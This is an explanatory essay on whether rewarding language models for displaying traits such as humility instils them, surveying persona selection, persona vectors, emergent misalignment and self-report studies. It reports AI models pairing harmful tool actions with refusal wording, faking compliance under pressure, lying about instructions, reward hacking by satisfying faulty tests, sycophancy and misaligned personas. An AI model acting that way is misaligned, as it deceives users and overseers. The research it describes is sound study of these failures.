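# Whether rewarding a language model for displaying a trait gives it the trait

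## What is being rewarded, and what would it mean to instil the trait?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have personalities because their developers train for them. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a lot of text how to continue a passage. Developers train the model further to make its answers useful, safe and pleasant to read. The part of this later training that shapes personality is called character training. In the textbook chapter *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert describes its target as the personality, values or manner of a model's responses. Anthropic, which makes Claude, added character training with Claude 3 in 2024, hoping for traits like curiosity and open-mindedness.

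In much of this work, a person or a second language model reads candidate answers and gives higher scores to those that show the trait. But whether someone is honest or humble depends mostly on how they act on many occasions, and a judge reading a single answer sees mainly its wording. So it is an open question whether a model trained on these scores acts on the trait afterwards or just talks as though it had it.

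*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) defines intellectual humility as recognising that one's beliefs may be fallible and revisable. If a developer rewards an assistant for sounding humble, the assistant may describe itself differently ("I know I can be wrong") and use more phrases like "perhaps" and "as far as I can tell". It may also act differently where humility matters, by correcting an answer when a user points out a real mistake, or by admitting ignorance where it used to guess. Self-description and phrasing make up the model's display of the trait, while its conduct is what it does, regardless of its wording.

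A model can display a trait in its text while acting against it in the same output. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tested models that can operate software tools. A judge model labelled 8.57% of the 16,822 cases with a substantive tool call as pairing a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection in the text. For Llama-4-Scout, the share was about half.

Humility shows a milder version of the split. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using search and other tools) questions on which the evidence clashed with what the model already held to be true. They scored whether the agent noticed the clash, whether it took a further step to resolve it, and whether a wrong final answer expressed any doubt. Some agents noticed the clash but left it out of the answer. Adding one clause to the instructions,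 asking the agent to name unresolved conflicts, changed the wording of answers a lot. On one set of multi-step questions, the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that expressed doubt rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

That was an instruction, not training, so it mainly shows how easily the wording changes. The measure also counts only wrong answers, so an agent that hedged on everything would get a perfect score. Admitting doubt is humble conduct only if the model does it more often when it is likely to be wrong.

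### How training reaches the words

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in books, news articles, code and web forums. It can then continue almost any kind of document in almost any voice. All later training is called post-training, and its methods differ in where the text comes from and what the training signal depends on.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies finished responses, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them, word by word. People or another model may write these responses. A related method, which Anthropic calls synthetic document fine-tuning, uses generated documents instead of chat transcripts. In preference optimisation, a person or a model marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other.

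In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from human raters, often through a reward model trained to predict their choices. It can also come from a judge model given a written description of the trait, a check against a known right answer, or ordinary users. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that was tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings and flattered people so absurdly that the company withdrew it within days.

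Training a model to imitate examples is different from rewarding it for its wording, so evidence about one may not apply to the other. If an example shows an assistant conceding a specific error and fixing it, the model learns to reproduce the concession and the fix along with the soft tone. A reward for wording applies to whatever the model wrote, and does not directly train anything the scorer ignores.

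*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models with a reward for correct answers, a partial reward for "I don't know" and a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining *r*, a model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of 2*p* − 1 from answering, so it does better to abstain whenever *p* is below (1 + *r*)/2. With *r* at 0.2, the threshold is 60%. The best strategy therefore depends on how likely the model is to be right, and in the experiments a modest *r* reduced wrong answers on multiple-choice questions with little loss of right ones. If a judge instead gave a bonus for humble phrasing, the bonus would be the same at every value of *p*, and the model could collect it by hedging everywhere.

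That reward for abstaining is also a reward for producing certain words. It is a reward for conduct because the reward for answering instead depends on whether the answer is true.

Commercial training tends to mix the two treatments. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward scored outputs containing the creature words higher than outputs for the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, yet use of the words rose by nearly the same proportion outside it. The words also appeared in the supervised fine-tuning examples for a later model, so the rewarded style was then also taught by example. This is a clear case of rewarded wording spreading, but OpenAI tracked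 vocabulary, not conduct. Few experiments reward wording alone and then test conduct, and most of the research trains on examples.

### What would count as a disposition

A trait here is a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones unlike the training data. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, use "disposition" in much the same way, for the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts. The definition is functional, so calling a model humble does not imply that it feels humble, or feels anything. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) likewise uses "belief", "value" and "preference" to describe measured behaviour and internal representations.

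Asking a model what traits it has is an unreliable way to find out. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models personality questionnaires and then tasks that tested risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving way to a user's opinion). About 24% of the links between reported traits and task behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that human research predicts, where chance would give 50%. Telling a model to be agreeable sharply raised its self-rated agreeableness but barely changed its sycophancy. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar mismatch in advice, where models that rated themselves as low in impulsiveness often recommended the impulsive option.

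Models' self-reports predict their behaviour somewhat better when the questions are narrower. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked models about their intentions for a specific task instead of their personality in general. Within one conversation, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions do, with an average correlation of 0.40 excluding the implicit-bias task. But a model that can still see its earlier answers may just be staying consistent with them. When the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the correlation held for honesty but collapsed for sycophancy. A claim that training has changed a disposition therefore needs a test of the model's behaviour in a fresh conversation, with no reminder of the trait.

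Stable behaviour isn't enough to show that a model has a trait either. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed 27,803 records of agents at work, from 80 models. They counted a feature of behaviour as trait-like only if it was stable within a task, carried over between tasks and distinguished models from one another. Of 318 candidate features, 79 met all three criteria, and these reduced to six underlying factors. Four of the six were about language, such as how talkative or how absolute a model's prose is. Since a way of talking can meet all three criteria, finding out whether a model with a stable humble style also acts humbly would require measuring what it does.

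For training experiments in particular, four checks do most of the work:

- The change should appear on tasks and in formats that the training did not include. A model trained on humble chat replies should also handle a coding error or a set of conflicting search results differently.
- It should persist under pressure. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek models professed strong commitment to compliance in every run, then broke it under pressure in 6.2%, 2.9% and 5.5% of runs respectively. A check on the verbal commitment would have passed all of them.
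- It should be specific to the trait. If training for humility also makes a model more apologetic and more flattering, it may have picked up a generally deferential manner.
- It should exceed what the same amount of training on neutral text produces, since fine-tuning on nearly anything shifts a model somewhat.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, come closest to meeting the whole list. They trained ten models, each on a set of short first-person reactions to everyday events written from one belief about the self, such as being incapable or being worthy. They then tested kinds of response left out of the training, such as how the model explains events or copes with them. They set out in advance what different results would mean. If the model had only associated the wording of the reactions, its other responses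 should change in no particular direction. If it had picked up a negative or positive register, all the negative or positive beliefs should rise together. If it had acquired the belief, its responses should shift towards that belief and no other.

Their neutral control trained models on emotionally flat replies to the same events. In three of the models, this raised the "worthy" responses by 13.9 to 24.4 percentage points, even though the replies had no worthy content. Training on worthy reactions added another 5.0 to 16.7 points. Without the control, much of this ordinary side effect of fine-tuning would have looked like an instilled belief. However, the main questionnaire records the first-person reply to which the model assigns the highest probability, which is closer to self-description than to conduct. Wu and colleagues tested conduct separately.

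### Two views, four outcomes

People who build and study language models disagree about whether rewarding a model for displaying a trait gives it the trait. On one view, training a model on what it says also affects how it acts, because the model learns from those words what kind of character it is playing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, hold that training on a response makes the assistant more like a character who would give it. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, report that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. They worry that if a model is taught always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, it could learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the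 person's needs.

The other view treats display as a layer that developers can change without changing the rest of the model. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that choosing a personality changes how the system communicates, but not what it can do or which safety rules it follows. Interconnects' *Character training*, a newsletter essay from early 2025, defined the practice as shaping the manner of a response "rather than the content"; Lambert's later chapter widened the definition to include values. The chapter also gives an example that supports the separation. Researchers fine-tuned one small model into several personalities, including a sarcastic, a caring and a poetic one, and asked each where to buy steroids. Every version refused in its own style. Because this was a single question that the starting model already refused, the example shows that conduct can stay the same when style changes,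 but not that it generally will.

Training a model to display humility could end in any of four ways.

1. The display changes and conduct does not. The model hedges more and corrects itself no more often than before.
2. The display changes and matching conduct comes with it. The model gives up wrong answers when shown good evidence, keeps right ones when the objection is bad, and admits ignorance mainly where it is ignorant.
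3. The display changes and some other conduct changes with it. The model might back down before any objection, or say "I don't know" to questions it can answer.
4. Nothing lasts. The humble manner fades in a long conversation, under a different role or after further training, and conduct is back where it began.

The third outcome is easy to mistake for the second. A model that gives way to everyone will correct itself more often, so a test that includes only real mistakes will count it as humble. The test has to include false corrections as well. The third outcome also complicates the dispute between the two views. It is evidence against a separable layer, since the trained words did affect the model's conduct, but the developer did not get the humility they wanted. A character who constantly voices doubt could be humble or just timid, and the training text may not show which.

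## Why might training on words change conduct?

In the text that language models learn from, how people talk tends to match how they act. Someone who writes gently to a grieving friend is more likely than most to help that friend in person, although novels and news reports also describe many charming people who cheat others. A model must learn these patterns to predict text well, so training it to write gently could also make it act somewhat more helpfully. The persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues in February 2026, develops this idea into an account of what post-training does.

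### Each example as evidence about a character

During pretraining, a language model learns to continue text. The essay gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that David wants it too. Continuing the story well takes some grasp of what David wants, what Linda knows and what someone in David's position might do. Over a vast amount of text, the model learns to portray many characters in this way, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems.

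Post-training mostly uses dialogues between a user and an assistant. At first, the model's predictions leave open whether the assistant is helpful, rude, manipulative or something else. Training the model to answer an input *x* with an output *y* gives more weight to characters who would probably give that answer, and less to those who probably wouldn't. Even after a lot of training, more than one kind of assistant remains possible, so the instructions and the earlier conversation still affect which one the model portrays. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting the system's behavior in a new situation by asking what the assistant character would do.

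Developers train assistants to behave in ways that some human-like character plausibly would, and the model can already portray such characters. Adjusting that ability takes less change than learning a new source of behaviour. This is the argument for thinking that training selects among existing characters, though training could in principle build something new.

Some experimental results fit this account. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. In another, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model saw no examples of Pangolin speaking German, but it answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. So training on a description of an assistant can change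 what a model does. But answering in German is a much simpler habit than honesty, and the experiment doesn't show that a description can give a model a disposition.

The account also predicts that well-meant wording can backfire. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. If a user asks about them, the assistant could say that it doesn't know what they are or that it can't share them. The first answer is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect that training on it would make the assistant more likely to lie about other things.

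### A worked update

By Bayes' rule, each character's new weight is its prior probability multiplied by the chance that it would give the observed reply, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The numbers below are invented, for a case in which pretraining leaves three candidates for the assistant and every training example is a warm reply.

| Character | Prior | Chance of a warm reply | After one warm reply | After five |
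|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind in word and deed | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Kind in word only | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Neutral | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.27 | under 0.01 |

For the last column, the products are 0.3 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.0983, 0.1 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.0328 and 0.6 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0002. Dividing each by their total of about 0.1313 gives the probabilities.

Five replies are enough to nearly rule out the neutral character. But the ratio between the two kind characters stays at 3 to 1, because both were equally likely to give each reply, and a thousand more such replies wouldn't change it. That ratio comes from how often speakers who talked warmly in the pretraining text also acted warmly.

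Conduct can still change a lot, in a direction that depends on what the model learned before this training. Suppose a user is about to make a costly mistake, and the three characters would warn them with probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, in the order of the table. The model gives a warning 59% of the time before training and 72% of the time after the five warm replies, although no training example contained a warning. If we swap the priors of the two warm-talking characters, as if most warm talkers in the pretraining text were insincere, the same five replies lower the rate of warnings from 45% to 38%.

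Training can change the 3:1 ratio only if it includes examples on which the two kind characters would act differently. A single reply that warns the user raises the odds in favor of the character who is kind in deed as well as word from 3:1 to 13.5:1 (3 × 0.9/0.2). An equally warm reply that doesn't mention the mistake lowers them to 3:8, making the character who is kind in word only more likely. A rater who scored only warmth would give both replies the same mark.

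Real training only roughly resembles this arithmetic, and nobody can measure such priors in a model, so it is easy to explain a result after the fact. When researchers found that training on insecure code could make models malicious in other ways, persona selection seemed to explain it. But most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the theory could perhaps have explained a harmless result just as well. One reply is that only the change from the original model matters. If malicious programmers are more likely than others to write insecure code, training on it should raise their weight, whatever it was before. This seems right, but the theory would be more convincing if its supporters wrote down more predictions in advance.

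### Traits as directions inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. If persona selection is right, some pattern in these numbers should correspond to the character the model is portraying. This pattern should already exist before post-training, and changing it should change the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to look for it. Given a trait such as sycophancy and a short definition, the method generates prompts that bring the trait out and prompts that suppress it. It averages the model's activations over each set of responses and subtracts one average from the other:

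persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Steering means adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activations while it writes. Steering with the "sycophancy" vector makes the model flatter the user, and steering with the "hallucination" vector makes it invent facts. Without steering, how active a vector is before a response begins helps predict whether the response will show the trait.

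The same measurement can predict what training will do. The researchers trained models on the real conversations that most strongly activated a trait's vector. Those models showed more of the trait than models trained on random conversations, even when a language model had filtered out the samples that openly displayed it. Some romantic role-play, for example, activated the sycophancy vector. Training on text can therefore strengthen a trait that the text doesn't obviously express, as persona selection would predict.

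However, the vectors come from responses to prompts that ask for a trait, and those responses contain both the trait's wording and its conduct. A "kindness" vector could therefore pick up warm phrasing, helpful action or both, so it might not separate the two kind characters in the worked example. The hallucination vector is more informative about conduct, because inventing facts is conduct whatever the model's tone.

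Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested whether persona vectors exist before post-training. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published copies from many points during pretraining. Early copies don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers had the model continue a story in which Alex, a character described as meaning to cause harm, finds a neighbour's lost wallet. Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early copies could still steer the finished chat model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that a simple classifier can detect emotion in the activations of a base model, which has had only pretraining, as well as in those of a chat model.

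One detail in the OLMo results fits the rival view that style is a separate layer. Supervised fine-tuning on polite examples weakened the effect of the "impolite" vector but not of the "evil" or "sycophantic" ones. Those weakened only after preference optimisation, which penalised harmful content. Training the model to be polite apparently did not make it harder to push towards harm. The evidence is indirect because the experiment measured how far a vector could push the model, not how the model behaved without one.

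### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and trickster, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role. These averages differed most along a line with fantastical characters at one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The models' default persona sat close to the reviewers, analysts and consultants.

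The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus its average activation across the roles it fully played. A model's position on the axis measures how much it is behaving like its default assistant. Steering models away from the assistant end made them more likely to fully adopt a role. For example, when Qwen 3 32B was told to be an economist, it went from naming its developer to claiming that it was born in São Paulo. The researchers also tested prompts that use role-play to elicit harmful content. Keeping activations above a minimum value on the axis cut harmful responses to these prompts by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on the ability tests they ran.

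Lu and colleagues also steered base models towards the assistant end of the axis. The models then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and as friendly or kind. The assistant therefore seems to draw on helpful human characters that were in the model before assistant training.

A model's position on the axis shows how assistant-like it is, not how good it is. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave harmful answers more often than models playing the angel. The position also changes during a conversation. Coding and editing kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant persona. If a model has a trait only as part of that persona, it may lose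 the trait when it drifts away from the persona.

### OpenAI's misaligned-persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow fields such as car maintenance, which made it behave badly on unrelated questions too. To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a very large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time. They trained the autoencoder on pretraining text because they expected that the features that mattered had formed during pretraining.

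The researchers took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most and tested each by steering. Ten had a strong effect on misbehaviour. The paper calls the strongest the "toxic persona" feature, and OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls it the "misaligned persona". In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a wartime pilot laughing about shooting at crowds. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced malicious answers, and steering the badly trained models away from it suppressed such answers.

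Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and retrieved recurring stories about villains and domination.

This is probably the best evidence that narrow training can change conduct through a character, because the researchers intervened on the feature and the behaviour changed in both directions. But the training examples contained bad advice, and giving bad advice is already conduct, so the experiments don't show that training on a mere display of a trait would activate the same sort of feature. The ten features also had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did lead to factual errors. So even if training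 selects a persona, the model may not take on all of its traits to the same degree.

### How much the persona leaves out

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but much less sure how complete the explanation is. They think the strictest version, in which fine-tuning only reweights characters the model could already portray, is somewhat too strong. Chat models have some features that their base models lack, though these made up under 1% of features in one study they cite. Some relate to refusals and to questions about the model's emotions, so a trained self-description might depend partly on new features rather than on a change of character. Researchers may also find reused features more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is.

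Lu and colleagues found that, in ordinary chat, the dimensions along which their characters differed accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in the three models' activations. These figures are a rough guide to scale and don't measure the share of behaviour that the persona explains, since much of the remaining variation probably reflects topic and grammar.

In another test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user about to flip a coin. Heads meant that the assistant would get a dice problem, and tails meant that it would have to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model showed no such preference. The assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote as the user, which would not happen if the model were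 purely a predictor of text. There are several possible explanations. For example, the model may have acquired the preferences itself, or training may have added the assistant's traits to everything the model writes.

These explanations belong to a range of views about whether the model has any goals beyond those of the character it plays. At one extreme, the model has alien goals of its own, which the assistant character hides. At the other, it only runs the character, as an operating system runs a program. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate view, in which a simple mechanism called a router switches between characters. A model trained to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics could learn to portray someone who knows and lies. It could also learn to switch, on that topic alone, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. No character lies in the second case, but the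 system still misleads the user. Similarly, rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" might teach it when to switch to a less informed character rather than when it is likely to be wrong.

Training can also damage a model's ability to portray characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a questionnaire about moral views while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the most extreme possible ratings 19% of the time before the training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The researchers' measure of how consistently a character answered when asked the same question repeatedly also fell, by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. The models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge. So training may change a model's conduct partly by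 making its characters cruder and less stable, and not only by selecting a different character.

### Whether the picture survives heavy reinforcement learning

Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning, with no human examples to imitate. They pursue a goal without portraying anyone. Marks and colleagues accept that enough reinforcement learning could give language models goals of this kind too. Companies did much more post-training during 2025, but they report an impression, which they did not measure, that the persona model predicted behaviour no worse than before.

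*A Case for Model Persona Research*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies malicious personas, treats a persona as a bundle of traits that occur together in pretraining text. It notes that the idea of an assistant assembled from such personas fits training on instructions better than it fits reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A commenter on the essay argues that a model which acts, sees the results and learns from them will develop some agency and a sense of itself. On this view, the model can still play other characters, but its central one no longer closely matches anyone in the training text.

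Some evidence supports the other side. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, and its written reasoning sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona. They suspect the character was already in the model and easy to find, because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. In the OLMo experiments, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the final stage of reinforcement learning changed the effect of persona vectors only slightly. But OLMo-3-7B is a small model, and Lu and colleagues tested no reasoning models. Most of the evidence about models' internals therefore comes from systems that have had little of the training the critics are worried about.

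Heavy training on tasks might also weaken the persona's traits without replacing the persona. For example, an assistant rewarded only for finishing its work could keep calling itself honest while treating more and more untruths as exceptions.

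## Why might the words change and the conduct stay the same?

When a reward depends only on a model's wording, training can make the wording humbler without changing how the model responds to correction. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer trains two assistants with a judge model that rates humble wording out of 10, and both average 8. When a user shows that an answer is wrong, one assistant revises it 70% of the time and the other 20%. Both earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the second assistant to revise its wrong answers more often.

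Revising may also lower the reward. Suppose a reply that gives up an earlier answer loses one point on average, perhaps because it sounds less decisive. When a user points out a mistake, the first assistant now averages 8 − 0.7 = 7.3 and the second 8 − 0.2 = 7.8, so the second earns more reward by talking humbly and keeping its wrong answers.

In practice, reinforcement learning compares individual replies rather than whole assistants. A common method has the model write several replies to the same prompt, then makes each one more or less likely depending on how far its score is above or below the group's average. If a reply that fixes a mistake and one that leaves it in both score 8, they get the same adjustment. If fixing the mistake lowers the score by a point, training makes fixes rarer.

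*One Bias After Another* (2026) provides some evidence that reward models penalize expressions of doubt. Ideally, a reward model would rank a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. All the reward models tested significantly preferred wrong answers without hedging. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Training an assistant on such scores penalizes it for admitting doubt. If the developer also rewards humble phrasing, the assistant could earn both rewards by putting a few modest phrases around a definite answer.

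Sun and colleagues point out a similar problem with agents. When a reward depends only on the outcome, an agent gets no more credit for flagging a conflict in its evidence than for confidently committing to an answer. In their tests, agents mentioned the conflicting answers most often in the first tenth of a run. People usually read only the final answer, so a rater may never see whether the agent detected the conflict or did anything about it.

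### Several motives can earn the same score

The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a more general version of this argument. Anything inside a model that influences its actions gains influence when those actions lead to reward. The essay's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. An agent motivated to write correct code does well, but one motivated by the reward itself does better because it also satisfies the tests that contain errors. So if the reward is flawed, an agent with the motivation the developer intended doesn't earn the most reward.

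A model could also learn a set of narrow habits, each of which works where training rewarded it. For humility, one might be using modest phrases when answering questions in a chat. This habit would score well with the judge but wouldn't affect what the model does when it edits files. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that models that behave identically in training can behave radically differently in deployment, depending on what motivated their behaviour in training.

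This argument shows that a model can earn a reward for wording without changing its conduct, but not that its conduct will stay the same. If several motives score equally well, the outcome depends on which one the model is most likely to learn, which depends partly on pretraining. In the worked persona update, training on warm replies made warnings more common even though no training example contained a warning. People who hold the two views can therefore agree about what the reward measures but disagree about the side effects of training on it.

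The argument also depends on the judge scoring only the phrasing. A judge that sees the whole conversation and has the right answer can mark down an apology followed by the same mistake. Even if the judge doesn't have the right answer, it is hard for a model to write a convincingly humble reply to a correction without conceding anything. I therefore expect the gap between words and conduct to be widest where the judge can't see the conduct, such as in tool calls or other conversations.

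### The superficial alignment hypothesis

One possible reason is that later training mostly teaches style. In the 2023 paper LIMA, Zhou and colleagues showed that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a strong instruction-following assistant. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If they are right, training on humble answers might teach a model little more than a humble format.

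Later work suggests the hypothesis is incomplete. Critics, including Lambert, pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more post-training than LIMA used. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated out the superficial part of what alignment teaches and added only that part to base models. This made the models safe and non-toxic, but they still did worse than fully aligned models on school maths problems and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

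The result on safety makes it harder to use the hypothesis to show that training leaves conduct unchanged, because declining to help with something harmful is conduct. If a superficial change can produce such refusals, then "superficial" here means something like "easy to add", and an easy change can still affect what a model does.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give the hypothesis a more precise form. They define the complexity of a task *T* at a performance level δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level:

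C(*T*δ) = the smallest len(*P*) such that program *P* scores at least δ on *T*

C(*T*δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program can also use a model's weights, θ. The hypothesis is then that, for many complex tasks, a short program is enough if it has access to a pretrained model. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, but the length of any program that works gives an upper limit. For some of the tasks tested, which covered maths, translation and instruction following, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Before post-training, reaching a model's best performance typically took megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude.

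None of these tasks tested a trait, and the definition doesn't favour either view of trait training. A few kilobytes might be enough to give a model a humble tone, or to pick out a humble character that it can already portray.

### Do models act as they describe themselves?

If display is a separate layer, a model's description of itself should be a poor guide to its behaviour. Han and colleagues tested this on twelve instruction-tuned models. The models played a card game in which turning over more cards brings more reward but also more risk. They also paired social groups with good or bad words, rated their confidence in factual answers, and answered moral dilemmas before and after hearing a user's opposing opinion. Where self-reported traits were significantly linked to behaviour, the link matched the direction seen in humans about as often as chance would predict.

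The researchers then told the models to adopt an agreeable persona and tested which measurements predicted its presence. A rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had the persona by about 52 (regression coefficient 3.95). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 1.03 (coefficient 0.03), which was not significant.

This striking difference is weak evidence about training, because the persona came from a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The result is still a mild problem for persona selection, since Marks and colleagues expect instructions to affect which character the model portrays. But the effect also depended on how the researchers wrote the persona. Across three ways of writing it, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from about −0.05 to 0.32, and the highest value was significant.

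It is also unclear what the sycophancy task measures. The dilemmas had no objectively correct answer, so a model that changed its answer may have done so to defer to the user or because the other opinion was reasonable. An assistant can also be agreeable without giving way, and many developers would be glad to have a model that is pleasant to talk to and no more sycophantic than before.

The choice of questionnaire matters too. Kocielnik and colleagues, a team that includes most of the same researchers, note that even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with specific behaviours above about 0.20. Their narrower questions predicted behaviour better, but the link with sycophancy disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. Persona prompts made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but did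 not restore the link with behaviour in any of the nine models where it had disappeared.

On implicit bias, models' stated intentions correlated negatively with their behaviour, at −0.59 in the same conversation and −0.66 in separate ones. The more strongly a model stated an intention to categorise people without bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. Rewarding the statement could therefore select for worse behaviour, although a correlation across prompts doesn't show what training would do.

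Larger models did better in Han and colleagues' tests. The share of links that ran in the same direction as in humans was 43–50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, the only one clearly above chance. None of the twelve models was a reasoning model, and all are well behind current systems, so the mismatch might have been a weakness of older and smaller models.

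More recent studies of agents suggest that the gap between what models say and what they do persists. Zhao and colleagues compared their six behavioural factors with self-reported personality in a large set of models. The average correlation had a magnitude of 0.11, compared with around 0.30 for matched traits and behaviours in people. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models to pick their typical behaviour on 23 aspects of everyday tasks, such as what they do when they can't satisfy every constraint. The models' answers only partly matched what they most often did.

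Zhao and colleagues' "responsible" factor measures only display, namely whether a model writes as if it were working alongside the reader, with words like "we", "please" and "thanks". Models that rated themselves as more agreeable scored slightly lower on it, if anything (*r* = −0.20, not significant). So a model's self-description may not match even its tone, and training one might not change the other.

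### Whose behaviour is the model describing?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether a model's account of itself is about that model at all. They tested twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine behavioural evaluations, each covering a range of situations. For sycophancy, the situations were exam subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each subject when a user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with the measured rates.

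| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its own answer, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own answer, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

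Blandfort and Pawar found that other models' descriptions of themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own description did. Part of that advantage could come from averaging, since the mean of several answers is less noisy than one answer. To avoid this problem, they also compared each model's answers with each model's behaviour separately. A model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

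The one consistent effect of asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general was that they predicted rates 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the evaluations where a high rate is harmful. Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than smaller models', although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small advantage.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models describe themselves using a general picture they have learned of how AI assistants behave. If so, training could change how a model describes itself without changing how it behaves. But their study is mainly about self-knowledge. A person can be humble and still be bad at predicting when they will admit a mistake, and the same may be true of a model. The results are a good reason not to accept "I would change my mind" as evidence of humility, but they are weaker evidence about whether training a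 model to say it would make the model humbler.

### Commitments and pressure

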